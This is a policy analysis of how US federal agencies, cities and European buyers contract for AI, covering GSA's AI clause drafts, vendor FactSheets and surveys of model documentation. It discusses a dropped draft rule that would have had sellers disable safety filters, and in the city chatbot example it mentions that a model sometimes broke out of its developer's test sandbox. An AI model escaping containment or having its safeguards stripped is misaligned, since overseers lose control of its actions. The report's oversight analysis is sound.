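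This test is useful and a vendor can run it cheaply, but it measures only whether a model treats two requests alike, which is one part of neutrality. A model that refused every political question would score perfectly but be of little use to an agency that needed a policy summarised. The result also depends on who chooses the topics and who grades the answers. Graders with political views, or another language model used as a grader, can add the bias the test is supposed to detect.

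The bigger problem is that the two principles can conflict. If one prompt asks for evidence that vaccines cause autism and its pair asks for evidence that they do not, a truthful model will answer the second much better, and the test will record a gap. The tester can leave out pairs where the facts clearly favour one side, but people often disagree politically about which pairs those are. The Energy Department's clause sharpens the conflict because it forbids a system to disfavour any "viewpoint", which would include false ones.

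OMB does not define "ideological dogma" or say how large a gap would violate the principles. An agency that wanted to end a contract would have to argue that the gap it found was serious, and the vendor could reply with a different set of prompts. A later administration could apply the same words to different opinions. Developers that sell one model to everyone might then adjust it to suit whichever officials were buying, and other customers would get the adjusted version too.

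The Federation of American Scientists found that AI guidance layered on top of ordinary procurement rules can be hard for agencies and vendors to navigate, especially when they need to work out when to assess risks. M-26-04 adds another layer, and each agency may add its own. Large developers can afford staff to answer several versions of the same question about bias. A small vendor reselling someone else's model will find that harder to afford, and may be unable to get the answers.

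## The General Services Administration's contract clause

The budget office left agencies to turn its principles on unbiased AI into contract terms. The version from the General Services Administration (GSA) may well reach the most sellers, because other federal agencies can order from the contracts GSA negotiates. The Multiple Award Schedule, for example, works much like a catalogue with the terms already agreed, so an agency that orders a chatbot through it gets GSA's standard clauses.

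A GSA clause is a natural template. GSA can add it to the Schedule's standing invitation to bid through a "refresh" and to existing contracts through a "mass modification". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) expected the AI clause to apply to all of GSA's governmentwide contracts. A developer selling to many agencies would then see the same wording each time.

GSA published a draft of the clause, numbered 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June. It issued the final text on 28 September, and the clause took effect on 19 October. The table shows some of the main changes.

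| Subject | March draft | June revision | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI, including AI that the seller uses to do the work | Language models that process government data | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and receives or produces government data |
| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity policies as the example of dogma | Required, without the example | No separate duty |
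| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Preference for systems under US control | Preference for systems under US control, with exceptions for some open models |
| Changes made to satisfy other rules | Seller discloses changes for any framework outside the US federal government, or any commercial one | Seller discloses changes for laws and policies outside the US federal government | Seller discloses changes for foreign governments |
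| Suspension | Until the seller fixes performance problems | Until the seller fixes performance problems | At any time |

Under the March wording of the disclosure rule, sellers would have had to report changes they made to comply with state laws as well as the EU's AI Act, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). MeriTalk reports that the final rule covers only changes made for foreign governments. A developer therefore does not have to report a safeguard it adds to comply with California's law, but must report the same safeguard if it adds it to comply with EU law.

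### Which purchases the clause covers

The March 2026 draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* applied to every contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" and made sellers responsible for other companies' AI that they used in their work. A consultancy that used a chatbot to help draft a report for an agency would have had to ensure that the chatbot's developer followed GSA's terms, even if the consultancy had no power over that developer.

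In June, GSA limited the clause to language models that process government data. It exempted models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and models incidental to the purchase. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) pointed out that GSA did not define "processed by" or "incidental".

The final clause applies only if the government buys a system in which the language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The consultancy's chatbot is now normally outside the clause. But the final text explicitly includes document and productivity tools that contain language models, so it may cover an office suite with a built-in assistant, which the June exemption would have left out.

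### The March rule against refusals

AI companies usually publish a policy on how customers may use their models, and they make the models refuse some requests. The March draft would have given the government a licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's or developer's "discretionary policies".

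Burr & Forman consider the refusal rule a clear response to the government's dispute with Anthropic. The Defense Department had demanded to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to prohibit certain lawful uses. The department then designated the company a "supply chain risk", and the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The similar wording of the rule and the department's demand supports Burr & Forman's view.

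GSA added one limit, that the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. This would have left alone the refusals that a developer trains into the model. Other refusals come from separate filters or the system prompt, and the seller would have had to remove those if they blocked lawful government work.

Suppose scientists at a public health agency ask how a toxin is made, and a filter blocks the answer. Under the March draft, the seller would probably have had to switch the filter off for them, even if the model had reached the developer's own threshold for biological risk. The refusal rates in the public system card would then no longer have described the product the agency was using.

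The argument for such a rule is that the government, unlike a supplier, answers to courts and voters for what it does. An agency can't plan its work if a company may decide halfway through a contract that some lawful task is unacceptable. But a filter also protects against people who don't share the government's purposes, such as a thief with a stolen password or an employee with a grudge. It was also unclear whether a safeguard counted as "discretionary" if the developer had promised it in a framework that California law requires the developer to follow.

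GSA removed the rule in June. EPIC, a privacy organisation that commented with other civil liberties groups, counted the removal among the draft's substantial improvements. The June licence covered only the work defined in the contract and, unless the contract specified otherwise, the model's "commercially available features". A seller could reasonably argue that its ordinary safeguards are part of the product it sells commercially.

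The final September text does not appear to restore the refusal rule. It still overrides a seller's commercial terms wherever the two conflict, according to Mondaq's (2026) comparison of the June and September texts. The clause therefore does not protect a seller's usage policy, but without the refusal rule it contains much less that could conflict with one.

### What happened to the "unbiased AI principles"

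The March draft copied the budget office's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, almost word for word. GSA's example of an ideological dogma, "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion", does not appear in the White House memorandum's statement of the principle. The draft required sellers to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles, and to check outputs regularly against verified factual sources. If an agency ended a contract because the seller had not complied with the principles, the seller was liable for reasonable costs of removing the system.

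In June, GSA deleted the example but made the ban on partisan judgments more detailed. A seller could not intentionally introduce such judgments through its choice of training data, retraining, the documents a model retrieves, its system prompt or any other configuration. GSA also put its criteria for foreign control in the section on unbiased AI, according to Holland & Knight, so that section now included rules on where a model's developer was incorporated.

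EPIC's coalition called the principles technically infeasible, poorly defined and vulnerable to political misuse. Its members objected that GSA had not explained how developers should implement or measure "objectivity", and warned that undefined standards of neutrality could make models less accurate and less safe. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) listed Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the firms with major objections to the revised draft, including to the principles.

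The final clause replaces all of this with one sentence, which FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* quotes in full. The seller must use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to respond to requests for facts or analysis, and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The model must still acknowledge uncertainty. The final clause drops the requirement to be a "neutral, nonpartisan tool" and the ban on encoding partisan judgments, and it shortens "historical accuracy" to "accuracy".

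The final wording changes what the seller's efforts must cover more than how much effort it requires, since "commercial efforts" was not a strict standard either. Suppose a model answers factual questions about the minimum wage correctly but writes much better essays for one side of the debate than for the other. Under the March draft, an agency could have said the model was not neutral. Under the final wording, the seller can reply that a request for a persuasive essay is not a request for facts.

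An official could still try to use the sentence politically, because "objectivity" is a flexible word. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could interpret it broadly, though he thought the shorter text gave officials fewer opportunities to do so. Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* and said it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, both technically and contractually.

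Tillipman also noted that GSA's options were limited because the president's executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. An agency that uses GSA's clause may therefore have to add its own terms on neutrality, as the Energy Department did, although a common clause is supposed to make that unnecessary.

### The documents a seller must provide

The final clause also still lets the government ask for documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", although it no longer states what they are. A seller has to look them up in the executive order or the budget office's memorandum and show how it tests for them, even though its duty to the customer is only to make reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity.

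The March draft gave the most detailed list. On request, a seller had to provide:

- proof that it was complying with the clause and the contract;
- an account of how the system makes decisions, including its logic and operating parameters;
- system cards or equivalent documents, consistent with the unbiased AI principles and with guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
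- evidence that its privacy controls worked;
- its methods of testing for breaches of the principles;
- known biases, limitations, concerns about truthfulness and measures of performance;
- any other information the agency needed to monitor the system or assess its impact.

Known biases could be commercial as well as political, so a seller would have had to disclose that a chatbot favoured an advertiser's products. This was stricter than the White House memorandum, which requires a card but makes information about bias tests optional. The two texts are closer on dangerous capabilities. GSA did not list tests for help with weapons or hacking, although an official could have requested them under the last item, which mentions the system's "risks".

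The draft called for "existing commercial documentation", which suggests that sellers did not have to run new tests. But the documents also had to be "sufficient to demonstrate compliance", and a company that had never tested for political bias would have had no such documents. GSA did not resolve this conflict in the March text. It also promised to keep confidential material private unless the law required disclosure, so the public would have learned little from what sellers submitted.

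In June, GSA kept the duty to document compliance on request but added an exception for trade secrets, including proprietary source code and model weights. The exception could make it harder for an agency to obtain evidence from inside a model, such as the activations that interpretability researchers study, but it would not prevent a developer from sharing a system card.

### Reporting weaker safeguards

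Developers often update a model while customers are using it, and an update can invalidate earlier test results. The March draft gave sellers seven calendar days to report any change that materially increased biased output or weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" in ways that affected lawful use or the quality of answers. The report had to explain the change and its purpose, how the seller had evaluated it, and any new limitations.

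The final clause keeps the seven-day deadline for telling a federal customer about a "material change that materially increases" bias, reduces guardrails or behavioural constraints, or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully. A developer that relaxes a filter against hacking requests might therefore have to report the change. The White House memorandum's four compulsory items include nothing similar.

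The seller would have to compare the model's safeguards before and after each update to meet this reporting duty reliably. The reported terms of the final clause do not require that comparison, and a seller that skips it may never discover that a safeguard has weakened. Because "material" appears twice, the seller could also decide that a small decline need not be reported, even if several small declines add up.

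Many sellers are resellers or integrators that do not control the model. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises them to put information-sharing duties into their agreements with suppliers, because they may depend on the developer to learn about changes.

The March draft also required a seller, before replacing a model, to make a reasonable effort to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The agency could then have checked for differences itself by running the same prompts through both. The spring and summer drafts both required 30 days' notice of certain planned changes.

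### The government's right to run its own tests

The clause lets the government test systems itself as well as rely on what sellers report. Under the March draft, it could run automated tests on a system at any time, using its own benchmarks for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chose. The seller had to supply the tools and interfaces needed to automate these tests on the live product. The final clause keeps the right to test, with the same open-ended list of subjects.

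This is an unusually strong right for a customer. A buyer under the White House memorandum mostly reads what the vendor sends, while a GSA customer can test how the product behaves under the instructions and filters that its own staff use. The March draft expressly covered the system "as deployed and configured for government users". Such a test can show how well the safeguards work, but it cannot replace an evaluation of the model's maximum capabilities with the safeguards removed.

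Under the March draft, the government could also keep its questions and methods secret, and it did not have to share the results. Secrecy helps prevent sellers from training their models to the test, but it makes a bad result harder to challenge. If an agency told a seller that its model had failed on bias, the seller could not check whether the questions were badly written or the grader was biased.

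"Unsolicited ideological content" is the vaguest item on the list. Presumably it means political opinion that the user did not ask for. If an official asks a model to summarise the rules on school meals and the model adds a paragraph calling for higher taxes, most people would call that paragraph unsolicited and political. A sentence on how many poor children miss meals is harder to classify, because readers will disagree about whether it is a relevant fact or an argument. GSA has not said how a benchmark should treat such cases.

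Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing for bias but objected to this phrase appearing in the same sentence. She worried that officials could label content "ideological" and then refuse to work with its supplier. The final clause adds to that concern because it lets the government suspend a model "at any time", without waiting for a failed test. Anex-Ries, however, welcomed the firmer right to suspend because AI tools often behave unexpectedly. An agency that finds its chatbot leaking personal data should be able to switch it off before anyone knows what went wrong.

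The clause sets no score that a model must reach. An agency may run benchmarks for evidence, but its officials decide whether to keep using the model. They may keep one that scores very badly or suspend one that passes every test.

### Traceability as a record of steps

Modern AI systems often do several things before they answer. A benefits chatbot might search a database, open two documents, pass a calculation to another program and then write its reply. The March draft required such a system to summarise these steps for the government. At minimum, the summary had to cover:

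- intermediate actions and decision points;
- which model handled the request, if the system chose between several, and why;
- how the system found its information, with links to the sources and relevant excerpts.

The final clause calls for "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight, intervention and traceability, suited to the contracted use. According to MeriTalk, a system that reasons, retrieves documents or acts as an agent must provide a summary of the steps it records. The government can see the summary in the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented programming interface with an audit trail. The clause specifies that the summary is not an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

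A record of steps is still useful. If the benefits chatbot gives someone the wrong payment date, an official may discover from the record that the chatbot opened last year's rules. But if it opened the correct rules and still gave the wrong date, the record would rule out one cause without showing why the model misread the text. Nor would it give the claimant a proper reason for the answer.

GSA's disclaimer is sensible, because nobody can yet reliably provide a full explanation of a language model's reasoning. If GSA had demanded one, sellers would probably have supplied plausible text that officials could not verify. The weakness is the phrase "steps it records", because a system that records little can provide only a thin summary. Whether an agency gets a helpful audit trail will depend on what it considers commercially reasonable when it signs the contract.

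### Who got what they asked for

Companies won most of the changes to the clause's reach. The ban on foreign components had drawn heavy criticism in March, because commercial AI products can contain open-source software from many countries. The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents government contractors, welcomed the risk-based approach that replaced the ban. It also welcomed the narrower licence, but still wanted a clearer scope, a phased timetable and changes to duties that it considered unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download (PSC, 2026).

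GSA met that last request only in part. The clause's duties now apply to subcontractors only if they handle government data, a principle that Nvidia had urged. Sellers also need not pass on the foreign-control rules for fully open models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. The exception does not cover models with only open weights, which include some of the best-known open models.

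The June revision had already capped the cost of removing a system and added a chance to correct problems before termination for cause, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported. The final text sets the cap at 25% of the affected order's value. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the whole proposal. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, saw many improvements in the final text but thought several provisions could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government.

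Tillipman influenced the rules on data. At a public session in July, she proposed a test for information about how the government uses AI, and the final definition closely resembles it. The definition protects records that exist because of government use and that reveal, individually or together, how the government works. For example, a thousand harmless-looking usage logs might together show that an agency was preparing an investigation.

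### A rule before the rulemaking

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its normal regulations for a whole group of contracts. This let it act without completing a formal rulemaking. In June, GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) had mentioned a deviation as one possible next step, and GSA then received more than 75 comments. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that the memo gives July as the month of approval, which is slightly puzzling because the comment period ran until 3 August and the final text includes changes that commenters requested.

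Tillipman had no objection to the procedure, because she thought the government had gone too long without adequate protections and had given industry a fair chance to respond. McSherry thought GSA should have finished the formal process before using the clause. Anex-Ries was unsure why GSA had moved faster, and hoped it had prepared the officials who would have to apply such a new kind of clause.

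The clause now applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in a Schedule refresh on 6 November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The formal rulemaking, with another round of public comments, does not appear to have started. The September text remains GSA's policy until the agency completes the rulemaking or withdraws the deviation.

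## Vendor questionnaires and model clauses of cities and European buyers

Federal buyers can demand documents from a vendor and run their own tests on its product. Cities and counties have less bargaining power and fewer specialists, so they depend more on what vendors choose to tell them.

In 2023, staff in San José, California, found vendors hesitant to answer questions about privacy and data use. Officials elsewhere had the same complaint, according to the GovAI Coalition's *Government AI Coalition*, and about 50 agencies met that November to form what became the coalition. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies (GovAI Coalition, 2025). Its AI FactSheet is a questionnaire for vendors of any AI system, from an audio classifier to a chatbot. Public buyers in the EU and Britain have their own, equally broad templates.

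### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

The coalition published its FactSheet in March 2024 and modelled it on earlier work by IBM. The first version, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, has 23 fields, most of them open questions. The fields on testing ask about:

- accuracy, including the test data, the metrics, the current level of performance and how a customer can monitor it;
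- the biases the tool exhibits and how it handles them;
- robustness, meaning how the system deals with unusual inputs;
- the conditions in which it performs poorly, and the errors it can make, such as hallucinations;
- how the system explains its predictions, and whether the people affected can understand the outcomes;
- human oversight, meaning whether a person can overrule an output and how the agency can report problems.

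On the form, vendors also state whether they or an independent party have studied the system's bias, accuracy or unequal effects on different groups. This is the only question that calls for a study's methodology as well as its results. For the other questions, vendors just write an answer. A later, undated revision, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems*, keeps these questions and adds a data protection field where vendors list the security frameworks and certifications they comply with. In August 2025 the coalition listed the FactSheet among its updated templates, along with a separate form for service providers.

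The FactSheet has no pass mark. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) tells procurement officers to require it and leaves the agency's chief AI officer, or equivalent, to decide whether the system is good enough. Whether a vendor with no test results wins the sale may therefore depend on the reviewer.

The coalition also offers a Vendor Agreement, which a city can attach to its contract. Its ten provisions cover subjects including performance, bias, human oversight and auditing, and it requires the vendor to submit a FactSheet and keep it up to date. Failing to submit one would be a breach, but a city would find it harder to use this duty to challenge a vendor that wrote "high accuracy" in the performance field. Each city adapts the agreement to its own needs, so the remedies can differ between cities.

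### The EU's model clauses

The EU's model clauses are closer to a contract than a questionnaire. A network of public buyers first published them in September 2023 and updated them on 5 March 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. They have a full version for high-risk AI and a light version for other systems, and come with a commentary. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position, and buyers who use it are fully responsible for doing so.

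The full version of the model clauses follows the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that could seriously affect people's fundamental rights. The Act has requirements on risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, and another on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The light version covers many of the same subjects. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems* lists them as transparency, risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. The light version encourages suppliers to provide technical documentation, instructions for users, logs and records as evidence. Neither list has a separate heading for bias, which the Act deals with mainly under data governance.

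A chatbot that tells residents the library's opening hours would need the light version at most, while a system that helps decide who receives a benefit would probably need the full version.

Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* explains that buyers attach the clauses, which contain only AI-specific provisions, to a procurement contract. If a supplier can't produce its test documentation, the buyer will probably have to rely on the main contract to withhold payment or claim damages.

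Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, called the 2025 update "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. He found that it mostly tightened cross-references to the Act and that the commentary gave buyers little help with applying the clauses. By contrast, Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map* claims that using the high-risk version ensures alignment with all regulatory requirements. That seems too strong, since the clauses' own disclaimer leaves the responsibility with the buyer. There appears to be no published count of the contracts that use the clauses.

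The clauses also do not give a city access to the Model Report that the developer of the underlying model may have written under the EU's Code of Practice, because that report goes to the AI Office.

### Britain's purchasing guidance

The UK relies more on general guidance. The Office for AI's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, from 2020, set out principles for buying AI and are described in the text as the first of their kind and not exhaustive. Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* summarises them by stage of purchase. It advises buyers to assess their data and the system's likely impact before inviting bids, set robust criteria for choosing a supplier, and test for security while managing the contract. The advice is sensible but does not specify which accuracy or bias results suppliers should provide.

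The Cabinet Office's *Improving Transparency of AI use in Procurement* (2024) warns that language models can produce plausible falsehoods and cannot identify their own errors. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Government issues policy note on transparency of AI use in procurement*, the note suggests that buyers "may wish" to require suppliers to declare any AI they are likely to use to deliver a service. The note also says officials should use AI to support their decisions but not rely on it, a principle of human oversight that does not include a way to test it.

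British public bodies can also buy AI through a central purchasing system, which has standard core terms and separate schedules for each order. The Government Commercial Agency, which was called Crown Commercial Service until 1 April 2026, runs the system. A November 2025 notice extended it. Buyers evaluate suppliers' responses and award the contract themselves, so a supplier loses the work over missing test evidence only if the buyer made that evidence a criterion.

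*Procuring trust*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, argues that many of the most important controls lie in testing evidence, governance and how the service runs after launch, not only in contract drafting. It also advises buyers to match liability to control, so that a supplier that controls the model's design and updates has obligations that reflect this. This is harder to do when the supplier is itself a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic.

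### Explaining one decision to one person

Suppose a city uses an AI system to read applications for a fee waiver, and turns down a resident because the system misread her payslip. To correct the mistake or appeal, she needs to know which rule the city applied and what income figure it used. Once the relevant rules apply, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will give people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to similar information from the organisation using the system, rather than from the developer. That organisation will have to explain clearly the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

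The FactSheet's question about how a system explains its predictions is weaker, because vendors can answer that it doesn't. In the coalition's sample, a fictional company admits that its audio classifier "largely remains a black box". That answer is honest, and it is harmless for sorting sound clips, but it wouldn't help the resident.

A frontier developer's interpretability research would not help her much either. Anthropic's steering experiments compare a model's behaviour across many scenarios and do not explain why one application failed on a particular day. Attribution graphs would be more useful because they deal with a single answer, but only specialists can interpret them, and the city's software vendor normally has no access to the model's activations.

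The resident most needs a reason she can check against the city's rules, and even a complete account of the network would not give her one. The city can do more to provide one through ordinary software design. The system can record the income figure it extracted and the page it came from, and an official can apply the rule and sign the letter.

### A city buys a chatbot

The gap between a system card and a FactSheet is easiest to see in a purchase. Suppose a small company builds a chatbot on Claude Opus 5.5 to answer questions about building permits and sells it to a city. The company has done no testing of its own and tries to complete the FactSheet from Anthropic's published system card.

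| FactSheet field | What the card offers | What the city still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | General test sets | Whether anyone has tried real permit questions |
| Performance metrics | Scores for general capabilities | How often the chatbot gives the right permit answer |
| Bias | General bias tests, which Anthropic's cards usually include | Whether residents who write in Spanish get worse answers |
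| Robustness | Tests of harmful requests and of the model as an agent | What happens with a misspelt street or an unusual building |
| Independent study | METR's pre-release testing | Everything the field asks about, since METR was mainly studying whether the model could speed up AI research |
| Explanation | Nothing the city could give a resident | How a resident can find out where an answer came from |
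| Human oversight | Nothing about this product | Who can correct a wrong answer |
| Data protection | Nothing about the seller's service | Whether residents' messages are safe |

The first four rows of the finished form would look adequate, and a hurried official could easily take a high score on a general benchmark as evidence about permits. The last three rows would be empty, and no card could fill them, because the answers depend on what the small company built around the model.

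There are no fields for much of the card, including its tests of whether the model helps with chemical and biological weapons, its cyber evaluations, its alignment assessment with the interpretability checks, and model welfare. The cyber section does not fit under data protection because it covers whether the model can attack other people's systems, not whether the city's data is secure.

Most of these omissions are reasonable for a permit chatbot, but omitting alignment would not be if the city later let the chatbot open records or change applications. A careful vendor might then mention under limitations that Opus 5.5 sometimes broke out of Anthropic's test sandbox, though the form does not prompt vendors to do so.

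A more basic problem is that the company can complete the form's "model information" field without naming Claude, because the field asks for a general description and gives "large language model" as an example. The city would then not know which card to read. It would also need to know the version, because the company might switch to a newer model a month after the sale. The form does ask how often models change and whether the customer can stay on the old one.

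### What vendors write

Real FactSheets have many of the same gaps. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted to the coalition by October 2025 and reports interviews with 19 people from vendors and public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology.

Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. Twenty-two got the lowest score for training data. Twenty-one FactSheets reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a metric without giving a number. None got the top score for performance, and none of the reported evaluations used a public dataset that a buyer could have used to test a rival product.

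One vendor of an office chatbot reported a precision of 79.5% against a target of 90% but did not describe the test. Another vendor answered the question about performance with a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". A city might well want to know that, but it does not measure the quality of the reports.

Kuehnert and colleagues found several reasons for the thin answers. The coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Vendors also feared that competitors would obtain their methods through public records requests. Companies that build on someone else's model often cannot describe its training data because the developer hasn't told them. Some suggested that the form include a standard list of common models, since "everyone is using GPT". That would also solve the naming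 problem in the permit example.

Some buyers don't want technical detail. One city official told the researchers that what mattered was how the AI solved the problem, not how it was programmed. The coalition mostly checks whether a FactSheet is complete, not whether it is accurate.

These vendors probably look better than vendors in general, because they had volunteered to join a coalition for responsible AI. But a vendor may tell a customer privately what it would not put in a public registry. The scores also involve judgement, and Kuehnert and colleagues had worked closely with the coalition, though this doesn't seem to have made them lenient.

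How widely cities use the form is less clear. The coalition aimed to collect 100 FactSheets by September 2024 and 200 by March 2025, but in August 2025 it reported only "50+". Kuehnert and colleagues, however, cite an estimate that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public bodies use the FactSheet. Both figures could be correct, since a vendor can give a city a FactSheet without adding it to the registry.

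The Federation of American Scientists proposes that states make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. This would give vendors a reason not to leave fields blank, but a vendor that doesn't know what data its supplier trained a model on still couldn't provide that information. Kuehnert and colleagues would rather use the FactSheet to start a conversation and supplement it with audits, pilots and tests. British buyers seem to have a similar problem with vendors' claims. In March 2026 techUK, a technology trade body, held a workshop on which questions help distinguish real evidence from marketing language.

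A city could test the permit chatbot by taking 100 questions from last year's inbox, having the permit office write the correct answers, and counting how many the chatbot gets right. An official could do this in a few days without knowing anything about neural networks, and the city would then have a performance figure, which 21 of the 39 FactSheets lacked.

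## What surveys of published model documentation found

Developers of large models publish much more about their testing than the vendors who build on those models do. Several research groups have counted what the published documents contain.

The broadest of these counts, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers seven kinds of social impact: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. The 2026 conference version includes 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 sources from after release, of which outside researchers produced 211 and developers 37.

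Each source got a score from 0 to 3 on each subject:

- 0 if it reported no evaluation;
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for X";
- 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method;
- 3 for enough detail to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers scored 0.77 on average and third parties 2.64. In a statistical model of the scores, third parties' odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times those of developers, depending on the subject. The estimate for labour conditions is unreliable because hardly anyone reported on them.

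The real gap is probably smaller than the difference between these averages. Reuel and colleagues found third-party papers by searching for terms related to the seven subjects, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A paper about bias will describe its bias test in detail, while a release report has to cover everything about a model. On the other hand, the developers' average seems to include some of their later reports, because the 186 release reports alone average about 0.56.

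### Bias and environmental costs

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers' reporting has declined, above all on environmental costs and bias. They give average scores for each quarter, and some quarters include only a few models. The table combines the quarters into years, weighting each quarter by its number of models.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Environmental costs | Sensitive content |
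|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

The fall in environmental reporting is large and fairly clear, but the evidence for a fall in bias reporting is weaker. In the third quarter of 2025 the bias score jumped from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023, though that quarter included only 11 models. Averages can also fall when new companies that never reported much enter the market. Comparisons within a single company avoid this problem and also show declines. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, up to Llama 2, but only mentioned it vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

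They also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One, from a company, said bias was not a priority and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another called the environment a touchy subject that companies prefer not to report on. The first interviewee said companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are, but the attitudes are consistent with the scores. Scores for sensitive content, which interviewees linked to a company's reputation, have held up better than those for the other two subjects in the table.

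Developers may also lack a good way to measure some of the subjects. One interviewee said most of the subjects had no meaningful tests. This is a fair excuse for not reporting on privacy, where methods are still poor, but not for leaving out energy use, which developers used to report. Only 8% of release reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outside researchers can't fill that gap without the company's records.

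### 947 names for the sections of a model card

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model. Most are a different kind of document from the long system cards of OpenAI or Anthropic. The 100 cards used 947 different section names. Instructions for use appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A regulator who searched the cards for a section called "Evaluation" would miss many of the results.

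More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned bias, though often only superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, which Anthropic treats as a regular part of its alignment work.

Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models score the public documentation of 50 models, at a total cost of less than $3. For each subject on a weighted list, the three judged whether the documentation was detailed, superficial or absent, and the majority decided. The weights are debatable. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk counts for 5% of the total, harmful manipulation for 4% and red-teaming results for only 1%. The documentation lost the most points on deceptive behaviour, hallucinations and child safety.

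### Two indexes of companies

Two other projects score companies instead of documents. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) uses 100 indicators on matters such as training data, the model itself and how people use it. The average for 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. (The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives the average as 40.) IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

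Scores fell partly because the researchers had made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges this change but still describes individual companies as less transparent, including Meta, which dropped from 60 to 31. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own transparency reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the researchers had to gather the information on six of the 13 companies themselves. That made them more likely to miss something, although they used an AI agent to look for material they had overlooked.

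The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) judges safety practices as well as disclosure. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the results table but a C+ in the text, and its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

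The index's section on risk assessment, the most relevant of its six, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, uplift trials and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for it, Meta got a D+, and no other company did better than a D-. The reviewers found that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model selected for the index, although Meta and Anthropic had reported such trials for earlier models. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad internal use, so they could not have warned its staff beforehand.

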